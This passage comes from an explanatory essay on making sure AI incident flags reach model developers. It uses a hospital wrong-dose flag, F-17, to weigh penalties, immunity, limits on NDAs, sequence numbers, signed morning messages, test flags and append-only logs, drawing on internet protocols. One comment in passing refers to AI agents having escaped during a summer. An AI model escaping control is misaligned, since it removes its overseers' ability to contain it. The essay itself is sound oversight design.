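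The manager could also hold F-17 until after the contract renewal. This would avoid much of the cost, and the manager could deny having withheld anything. A penalty should therefore cover late flags as well as missing ones.

The table changes the illustrative values to show how different remedies could work.

| Change | Cost | Benefit | Penalty | Discovery must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 400 | 20% |
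| A duty that doubles the penalty | 100 | 20 | 800 | 10% |
| Confidentiality and immunity | 40 | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| Quicker fixes for companies that report | 100 | 60 | 400 | 10% |
| All of these | 40 | 60 | 800 | No discovery needed |

In the last row the benefit exceeds the cost, so the company would forward F-17 even if nobody could ever catch it withholding one.

### Mandatory duties and their side effects

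A legal duty raises the penalty. Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the illustration, a penalty of 4,000 lowers the required chance of discovery to 2%. But a company that believes its chance of being caught is practically zero won't respond to a fine of any size.

A large fine can also produce too many flags. If the law punished only withholding flags, a cautious software company would forward everything, including the roughly 1,000 false flags in the earlier detector example. A duty limited to flags that a qualified person has checked would cover F-17 without overwhelming the developer.

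Schnurr warns that broad or speculative information requests to suppliers could crowd out legitimate ones, and that suppliers might withdraw from high-risk fields such as medicine if their duties seem excessive or uncertain. The argument is weaker for flags, because receiving a few lines of text takes a developer far less work than answering detailed questions about its model.

The AI Office could take a smaller step without new legislation. Article 25(4) allows it to recommend voluntary contract terms for providers and their suppliers. Those terms could require each company to forward checked flags within 24 hours and the developer to acknowledge them.

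### Confidentiality and immunity

Confidentiality makes forwarding a flag less risky for the intermediary. The software company may fear that forwarding F-17 will expose its added instructions or embarrass it in front of other customers. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give especially sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would check it without disclosing it more widely. A third party could likewise check the software company's instructions and tell the developer only whether they account for the wrong dose.

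Confidentiality can also keep lessons from people who need them. Accascina recommends keeping individual reports confidential while publishing what others can learn from them. Any exceptions would be narrow, documented and temporary. A company could correct errors before publication but couldn't decide alone whether it was safe to publish. For F-17, this would mean warning other hospitals about dosing intervals without naming the hospital or the software company.

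TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration waives fines for inadvertent violations that pilots report within 10 days, except in cases involving crimes, accidents or repeat offenders. SAFE offers no formal immunity of this kind. Axios reports that the alliance is relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence, and an NVIDIA executive said there had been "very little pushback".

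A similar rule for AI might waive a regulator's fine for an honest mistake in the software company's instructions, provided the company forwarded F-17 within two days. It needn't stop the patient from claiming compensation. The rule shouldn't exclude accidents as aviation's does, because the companies with the most urgent flags would then have the least protection.

In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers or voters would grant AI companies immunity after a summer in which agents had escaped. He pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft's movements without a report, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on evidence that companies volunteer. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

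Flores's comparison with air traffic control is the stronger objection. A pilot who enters restricted airspace has good reason to think someone saw the plane on radar, so the promise of a waived fine is worth having. The software company, however, may think nobody will connect it with F-17. Immunity would remove one of its reasons for staying silent but give it little reason to report. Immunity would work better alongside an independent way to discover withheld flags.

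### Limits on non-disclosure agreements

A company that wants to forward F-17 may have signed a contract that seems to forbid it. The hospital's agreement with the software company might treat every conversation as confidential. The software company might have promised the cloud platform not to discuss faults in the platform's services. An employee who reads these clauses cautiously will ask the legal department before forwarding F-17, which will delay it.

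Some laws already limit such agreements. The US Securities and Exchange Commission prohibits companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it. Under California's SB 53, frontier AI developers may not prevent certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. Both rules mainly protect people who go to a public authority, and SB 53 protects only the developer's staff, so neither would clearly help an employee of the software company who wanted to send a wrong-dose flag to another business.

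A contract could solve most of the problem with one sentence, such as "Nothing in this agreement prevents either party from sending a minimal incident flag to the developer of the model, a coordinator or a regulator." Everything else would stay under the usual protection. Companies could object that even a short flag reveals which model a product uses. That is sometimes commercially sensitive, but the developer will usually learn little from the flag that the platform couldn't already tell it.

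A ban on restrictive clauses would be more reliable than a model clause, since the hospital may have little power to negotiate. The ban would make forwarding easier for companies that already wanted to do it and remove an excuse for those that didn't, but it wouldn't make anyone forward F-17.

### Making honest congestion reports pay

Internet engineers have tried to design the incentives into the protocol itself. ECN tells a sender about congestion but relies on the sender to slow down. The network provider closest to the sender can't easily check, because routers further along the path add their marks after the packets have left its network. In 2005 Bob Briscoe, who later co-wrote the AccECN standard, and several colleagues proposed a remedy called re-feedback:

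1. The receiver reports congestion to the sender, as in ECN.
2. The sender declares that amount of congestion in the headers of its next packets, where every network on the path can read it.
3. The sender's network provider counts the declarations against an allowance and slows down customers who exceed it.
4. An auditor near the receiver compares the declared congestion with the marks that have accumulated on the packets. If the sender has declared too little, the auditor discards some of its traffic.

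Suppose routers mark 2% of a sender's packets. If the sender declares 1%, the shortfall grows until the auditor starts discarding packets. If it declares 3%, it uses up its allowance faster than necessary. Declaring 2% avoids both outcomes, so even a sender indifferent to other people's traffic has a reason to be honest.

The IETF developed the idea under the name Congestion Exposure, or ConEx, and published experimental specifications for TCP and IPv6 in 2016. The working group has since closed, and ConEx never came into general use. It needed new software on senders' computers and equipment to police and audit their traffic. A sender would gain nothing by declaring its congestion until its network provider rewarded it, and a provider had little reason to buy the equipment while few senders declared theirs.

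A version for incident flags might require the software company to declare how many checked flags it received each month. An auditor would compare the declaration with the number its customers sent and charge the company for any shortfall. The charge would have to depend on the shortfall alone, because a company that paid for every flag it declared would have a reason to discourage hospitals from raising them. Counting declarations against an allowance is reasonable in ConEx, where the sender contributes to the congestion it declares, but the software company didn't train the model.

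The audit would also be harder. A ConEx auditor finds the sender's declaration and the routers' marks in the same stream of packets, but an auditor here could not see both the hospital's record of F-17 and the developer's record of what arrived at any single point on the path.

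## How to detect that a flag is missing

A penalty for withholding F-17 works only if somebody finds out that the developer never received it. The developer can't tell from silence alone, because a month without flags may mean that the model caused no incidents, that nobody noticed the incidents it caused, or that an intermediary lost the flags. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) describes the same problem with audit records, where an auditor can't distinguish a period in which nothing happened from one whose records somebody deleted. The developer can detect a loss only if it expects something that then doesn't arrive.

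### Sequence numbers and scheduled messages

The hospital can number its flags. If the developer receives F-16 and F-18, it knows that F-17 is missing and can ask for it. The hospital has to assign the numbers itself, because if a software company renumbered the flags it forwarded, the developer wouldn't see the gap. The hospital also needs a separate series for each developer, or a developer would see a gap whenever the hospital flagged another company's model.

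A gap in the numbering appears only when a later flag arrives. If the hospital raises four flags a year, F-18 may come three months after F-17. A model that gives one dangerous dose a week would give about 13 more in that time. If the software company's gateway deletes every flag, F-18 won't arrive either.

A scheduled message closes most of this gap. In the echo design, the hospital already sends a list of its open flags each morning. It would now send the list even when it is empty, sign it, and add the date and the number of its latest flag. If there are no new flags, the number is the same as the day before, 16. The morning after the nurse finds the wrong dose, the number is 17, and a developer whose latest flag is F-16 can ask for F-17 that day. If no message arrives, either the return path or the hospital's system has failed.

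The developer must know which hospitals should be sending messages. Each hospital should register with the developer directly, because the software company could leave a customer off any list it supplied.

### A working example from email

Email providers already use a scheduled report of this kind. Many mail servers encrypt a connection only if the receiving server offers encryption through a command called STARTTLS. An attacker between the two servers can delete the offer, and the sender may then send the message unencrypted. The receiving server may detect nothing unusual.

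*SMTP TLS Reporting* (Margolis, Brotman and colleagues, 2018) gives the receiving side a way to learn when senders fail to set up encryption. As in DMARC, the owner of a domain publishes an address for reports, and senders report to it daily. The reports give the number of successful and failed attempts and the reasons for the failures.

The sample report in the standard lists 5,326 successful sessions and 303 failures. In 200 of the failures the receiving server appeared not to offer encryption, which could mean a misconfigured server or an attack.

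The count of successes also serves as what Margolis and colleagues call a "heartbeat", because it shows that reporting works even when nothing has gone wrong. A hospital could report a similar count, such as "Staff checked 40 conversations and found no fault". This would give the developer some reason to think that the model behaved well, whereas a report of "no flags" could come from a hospital where nobody checks.

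Reports sent by email must carry a valid signature, and the sender must deliver them even when encryption fails. Requiring encryption would block a report just when the domain owner needed it.

Margolis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can remove the offer of encryption may also be able to hide the record containing the reporting address, so the sender never learns where to report. They suggest letting senders store the record for longer, or protecting it cryptographically. A software company could likewise fail to give the hospital the developer's address, so the hospital should get the address when it buys the assistant and check it against the developer's website.

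### Test flags

The morning messages could arrive every day while real flags disappear, since a filter can easily tell them apart. A test flag, a harmless flag sent to check the return path, is more like a real one. If the software company's systems drop 20% of flags, whatever they contain, ten test flags have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of revealing at least one loss.

That figure depends heavily on how the software company chooses what to drop.

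| What the software company does | Tests at risk of loss | Chance that ten tests reveal a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drops 20% of all flags | 10 | 89% |
| Drops 5% of all flags | 10 | 40% |
| Recognises half the tests and forwards them, but drops 20% of other flags | 5 | 67% |
| Drops 20% of severe flags only, and two tests describe severe cases | 2 | 36% |
| Drops every severe flag, but no test describes a severe case | 0 | 0% |
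| Recognises and forwards every test | 0 | 0% |

In the last two rows, the tests don't detect the lost flags, and they also do harm, because ten successful deliveries would reassure the hospital about a path that loses its most important flags.

A test flag should cite a real conversation, because the software company can check its logs. The hospital should ask the assistant a question on behalf of an invented patient, then write a discharge plan that contradicts the answer. The software company doesn't have the plan, so it can't easily tell that the error is fictitious. The developer needs to know which flags are tests, or it would count them as evidence against its model. The hospital could send it a confidential list of test identifiers in advance. The contract should state that there will be tests, but not which flags they are.

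Briscoe and colleagues describe a similar check for ECN. The sender puts a congestion mark on its own packet, or skips a sequence number, and sees whether the receiver reports it. They advise doing this sparingly, because a mark set by the sender can conceal a real one.

The ECN sender's test covers the whole loop, including whether the receiver detects the mark. The closest equivalent would be for the developer to plant a wrong answer for an invented patient and wait for someone at the hospital to flag it. Unlike the hospital's own tests, this could reveal that nobody was checking the answers. The developer would need the hospital's agreement and a reliable way to keep the wrong answer from reaching real patients.

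### Finding packet sizes without error messages

The firewalls that discard packet-size errors led internet engineers to a method that works without those errors. Mathis and Heffner (2007), in *Packetization Layer Path MTU Discovery*, have the sender start with small packets and try larger ones:

- If the far end confirms that a larger packet arrived, the sender adopts the new size.
- If only the larger packet goes missing, the sender assumes that it was too big.
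- If other packets go missing too, the result is inconclusive, and the sender tries again later.

*Packetization Layer Path MTU Discovery for Datagram Transports*, by Fairhurst, Jones and colleagues, extends the method to protocols that don't confirm delivery themselves. It requires the receiver to confirm each test packet in some way, and recommends that test packets contain no user data that the sender would have to resend.

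The hospital should be equally wary of relying on failure notices. It is useful to know from the mail system that F-17 bounced, but F-17 may fail to arrive without a bounce, so only the developer's signed acknowledgement is evidence of delivery.

Comparing different tests can also help locate a fault. The hospital might send a short flag about a billing question, the same flag with a large attachment, and a flag about medicines. If all three disappear, the whole path is probably down. If only the flag about medicines disappears, the cause is more likely a filter or a triage rule. Mathis and Heffner can draw a conclusion from one lost packet because a mistake only leaves packets smaller than necessary. The hospital needs more evidence before accusing a supplier, such as three missing tests in a row, which, as with unanswered retries, are unlikely to be chance.

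### The ECN nonce and why it failed

An ECN receiver can get its data faster by hiding congestion marks, because the sender then doesn't slow down. Spring, Wetherall and Ely (2003), in *Robust Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Signaling with Nonces*, proposed a way to catch it. A nonce is a random value that somebody uses once, and here it is a single bit, 0 or 1:

1. The sender hides a random bit in the ECN field of each packet, using the two codes that both mean "this packet may carry a mark".
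2. A router that marks the packet overwrites the field and so destroys the bit.
3. The receiver adds up the bits and reports whether the total is odd or even.
4. The sender compares the report with its own total.

Suppose the bits are 0, 1 and 1. A receiver that got all three packets unmarked can correctly report an even total. If a router marked the second packet, the receiver gets only the 0 and the final 1. To hide the mark, it has to guess the missing bit, with a 50% chance of being wrong. The sender would catch a receiver that hid five marks, each in a separate acknowledgement, about 97% of the time. Equipment along the path also can't remove a mark without guessing the missing bit.

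The nonce never came into general use. Black (2018), in *Relaxing Restrictions on Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Experimentation*, reports that it worked as specified and was used in some limited environments. A server's use of both codes would have been a possible sign of the nonce, but a study based on 2014 data found no server using both among 581,711 web servers tested over IPv4, the older internet addressing system. Over the newer IPv6, four of 17,028 servers used both, and faulty equipment could explain those. The IETF ended the nonce experiment to free the second code for other experiments. AccECN now uses the nonce's bit in the TCP header.

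Receivers also didn't have to return the total, so a dishonest one could behave like the many that had never adopted the nonce. Spring and colleagues allowed senders to slow down any receiver that didn't return it, but while adoption was low that would have penalised almost every receiver. Briscoe and colleagues object that the nonce relied on misbehaving receivers to volunteer the information that exposed them.

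Its main idea, requiring evidence for a claim that nothing has gone wrong, still suits incident flags. The hospital's signed morning message provides that evidence. To hide F-17, a software company would need a message with today's date and 16 as the latest number, which only the hospital can sign. The company can forward the genuine message, which reveals that F-17 exists, or withhold it, which the developer will notice. A signature is also practically impossible to guess, unlike the nonce's single bit. But the morning message could fail for the same reason as the nonce if it is optional. Companies that want to hide flags would have the least reason to adopt it, so hospitals would have to make it a condition of buying the product.

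### Signatures, encryption and append-only logs

Cryptography can protect a flag in several ways, but none of them forces an intermediary to deliver it.

| Safeguard | What it provides | What an intermediary can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The developer can detect a change to what the hospital wrote | Delete the whole flag |
| Encryption | Only the developer can read the protected fields | Delete flags without reading them |
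| Append-only log | Nobody can secretly remove a flag after its entry | Keep its own copy from reaching the developer |

Like the fingerprint in the developer's acknowledgement, the hospital's signature should cover only the fields the hospital wrote, and the software company should sign what it adds. A signature that covers more can fail because of harmless changes. Briscoe and colleagues note that TCP's authentication option can detect tampering with ECN feedback but is often too brittle to use, because equipment along the path alters packets for ordinary reasons.

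Encryption makes test flags more effective. If the cloud platform can't read a flag's severity or description, it can't single out the severe cases. It could only drop flags indiscriminately, which ten tests are fairly likely to reveal. The benefit is smaller at the software company, which may have the conversation in its logs and can guess why the hospital is complaining. The identifier, time and product name have to stay readable so that the company can add the model version. Encryption also prevents the company from removing a patient's name that the hospital missed.

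An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or remove old ones unnoticed. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The log calculates a fingerprint of every entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, calculates fingerprints of the pairs, and continues until one is left, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. The log can then provide two kinds of proof:

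- An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. With a million entries, it needs only about 20 fingerprints.
- A consistency proof shows that today's log contains everything in an earlier version, in the same order, with new entries only at the end.

The IETF's SCITT architecture (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) applies the same principle to signed statements, mainly about software. In Kamimura's summary, a company submits a signed statement to a transparency service, which checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt that proves inclusion. The hospital could submit a fingerprint of F-17 and keep the receipt as evidence that the flag existed on the date of submission.

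Kamimura's proposal, VAP, would use SCITT to record the decisions of AI systems. Like AIRP and CRP, it is an individual Internet-Draft, and its January 2026 version expired on 12 July. Under VAP, the service would also regularly publish the log's root somewhere outside the service's control, because a dishonest operator could otherwise rebuild the entire log with different contents.

Inclusion and consistency proofs cover only what somebody has entered, so VAP's claim to make records "provably complete" needs some qualification. If the software company controls the entries and never enters F-17, both proofs will still succeed. Kamimura also recommends sequence numbers, which would reveal the gap if the hospital had assigned them before the software company saw the flag. It is simpler for the hospital to make the entry itself. Companies that issue website certificates have a strong reason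 to log them, because major browsers reject new certificates without evidence of logging. By contrast, nobody currently refuses to use an AI model because its flags are missing from a log.

A permanent log also conflicts with a patient's right to have data deleted. Kamimura suggests logging only a fingerprint and keeping the data elsewhere, or encrypting the data and destroying the key when someone asks for deletion. For a flag as short as F-17, the hospital should add a long random value before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise somebody could work out the flag's text by trying likely wordings until one matched the fingerprint.

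### How much a second route helps

Suppose the route through the software company loses 10% of flags and the route through a coordinator loses 20%. If the failures are independent, sending F-17 by both routes cuts the chance of losing it from 10% to 2% (0.1 × 0.2).

The routes may share a weak point. The coordinator might pass flags to the developer through the same cloud platform, or one legal team might review the flags on both routes. Suppose the shared part blocks 5% of flags, and each route's other losses are independent and bring its total to the same 10% or 20%:

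- Other losses on the software company's route: 1 − 0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5.3%
- Other losses on the coordinator's route: 1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 15.8%
- Both routes miss the flag: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.158 ≈ 5.8%

The combined loss is almost three times as high, although neither route has become less reliable. In the worst case, the coordinator's route misses every flag that the software company's route misses, so the combined loss is 10% and the second route adds nothing. A shared legal team could bring the loss of severe flags close to this worst case, since it would probably hold back the same ones from both routes.

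Two routes also let the developer estimate how many flags it never saw. If hospitals send 100 flags by both routes, and 90 arrive by one and 80 by the other, about 72 should arrive by both, provided the routes are independent. The developer can then estimate the original total as 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100. Since it has seen 98 different flags, it can estimate that about two are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

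With the shared weak point, about 75.8 flags arrive by both routes, and the same formula gives a total of 95. The developer has seen about 94 different flags, so it would conclude that one is missing when six are. Comparing the routes can't reveal flags that the shared part blocked, because those flags don't arrive by either route. Before relying on a second route, the hospital should ask which platforms, suppliers and reviewers the routes have in common.

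### A combined design for F-17

The following design is an illustration that combines these safeguards with the acknowledgements and echoes described earlier.

1. **Before using the assistant,** the hospital registers with the developer, obtains its address and public key, and sends a test flag by each route.
2. **When the nurse finds the wrong dose,** the hospital gives the flag the number 17, signs its fields, encrypts the severity and description, and sends it through the software company and a coordinator.
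3. **The same afternoon,** the hospital enters a fingerprint of F-17 in an append-only log and keeps the receipt.
4. **Every morning,** the hospital sends a signed message by both routes with the date, its latest flag number and its open flags.
5. **The developer** compares the numbers with the flags it has, and contacts the hospital directly if one is missing or if no morning message arrives for two days.
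6. **Every month,** the software company's customers send a few test flags, including some that describe severe cases.

The table assumes that the hospital sends F-17 on the afternoon of day 1.

| What goes wrong | What reveals it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The software company's gateway deletes F-17 | The coordinator's copy arrives alone | Day 1 |
| Both routes lose F-17 but forward the morning message | The latest number is 17, and the developer has only F-16 | Day 2 |
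| Both routes block everything from the hospital | Two morning messages are missing | Day 3 |
| An employee rewrites the description | The hospital's signature no longer matches | When the flag arrives |
| The software company denies that F-17 existed | The log receipt | Whenever someone checks it |

The morning message contributes the most to detecting missing flags and costs the least, so a hospital that can make only one addition to the echo design should choose it. The log matters mainly in a later dispute, so small hospitals might reasonably leave it out.

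### Costs and false alarms

A missing morning message usually means an ordinary fault. Suppose 200 hospitals send one each day and 1% fail to arrive. If every missing message raised an alarm, the developer would get two false alarms a day and, at ten minutes each, spend about 120 hours a year on them. Waiting for two missing messages in a row would reduce the false alarms to about seven a year if the faults are independent. The real number would be higher, because a mail server that is down on Monday may still be down on Tuesday. The model may also give another dangerous dose during the extra day of waiting.

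Test flags could take up far more time. If the software company serves 200 hospitals and each sends ten tests a month, a triage team that spends ten minutes on each test would need about 333 hours a month. But the tests check the software company, so its customers can share them. Ten tests a month among all 200 hospitals would take less than two hours of the team's time and give the same 89% chance of revealing that 20% of flags are being lost. The hospitals would have to pool the results, and they could miss a fault that affects only one customer.

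The design also reveals information that some parties would prefer to keep private. The morning messages show the developer which hospitals use its model and how often they find faults, and the software company may regard its customer list as confidential. Margolis and colleagues warn that email failure reports can similarly reveal a sender's software and sometimes its region. In a public log, even fingerprints would show how many flags each hospital raised, which might make the most careful hospital look like the most dangerous. Hospitals should therefore make their entries under a code name.

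### What the design would still miss

If nobody at the hospital checks the assistant's answers, or a manager discourages nurses from raising flags, the morning message will truthfully give the same number every day. The developer can look for unusual silence by comparing the hospital with similar ones. If those average three flags a month, a hospital with the same rate of reporting would have no flags in about 5% of months, and would go a whole quarter without one about once in 8,000 quarters. Briscoe and colleagues suggest a similarly rough test for networks that erase ECN marks, in which the sender checks whether almost all its data arrives with the ECN field cleared. Hospitals differ more than packets do, so the developer should call the hospital to ask about a low count rather than accuse it of underreporting.

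A determined software company could also forward every flag and message but obstruct the investigation. Once the developer knows about F-17, it can get the flag and the conversation directly from the hospital, but it would still need the instructions that the software company added to the patient's question. If the company withholds them or has deleted them, the developer may be unable to tell whether its model or those instructions caused the wrong dose.
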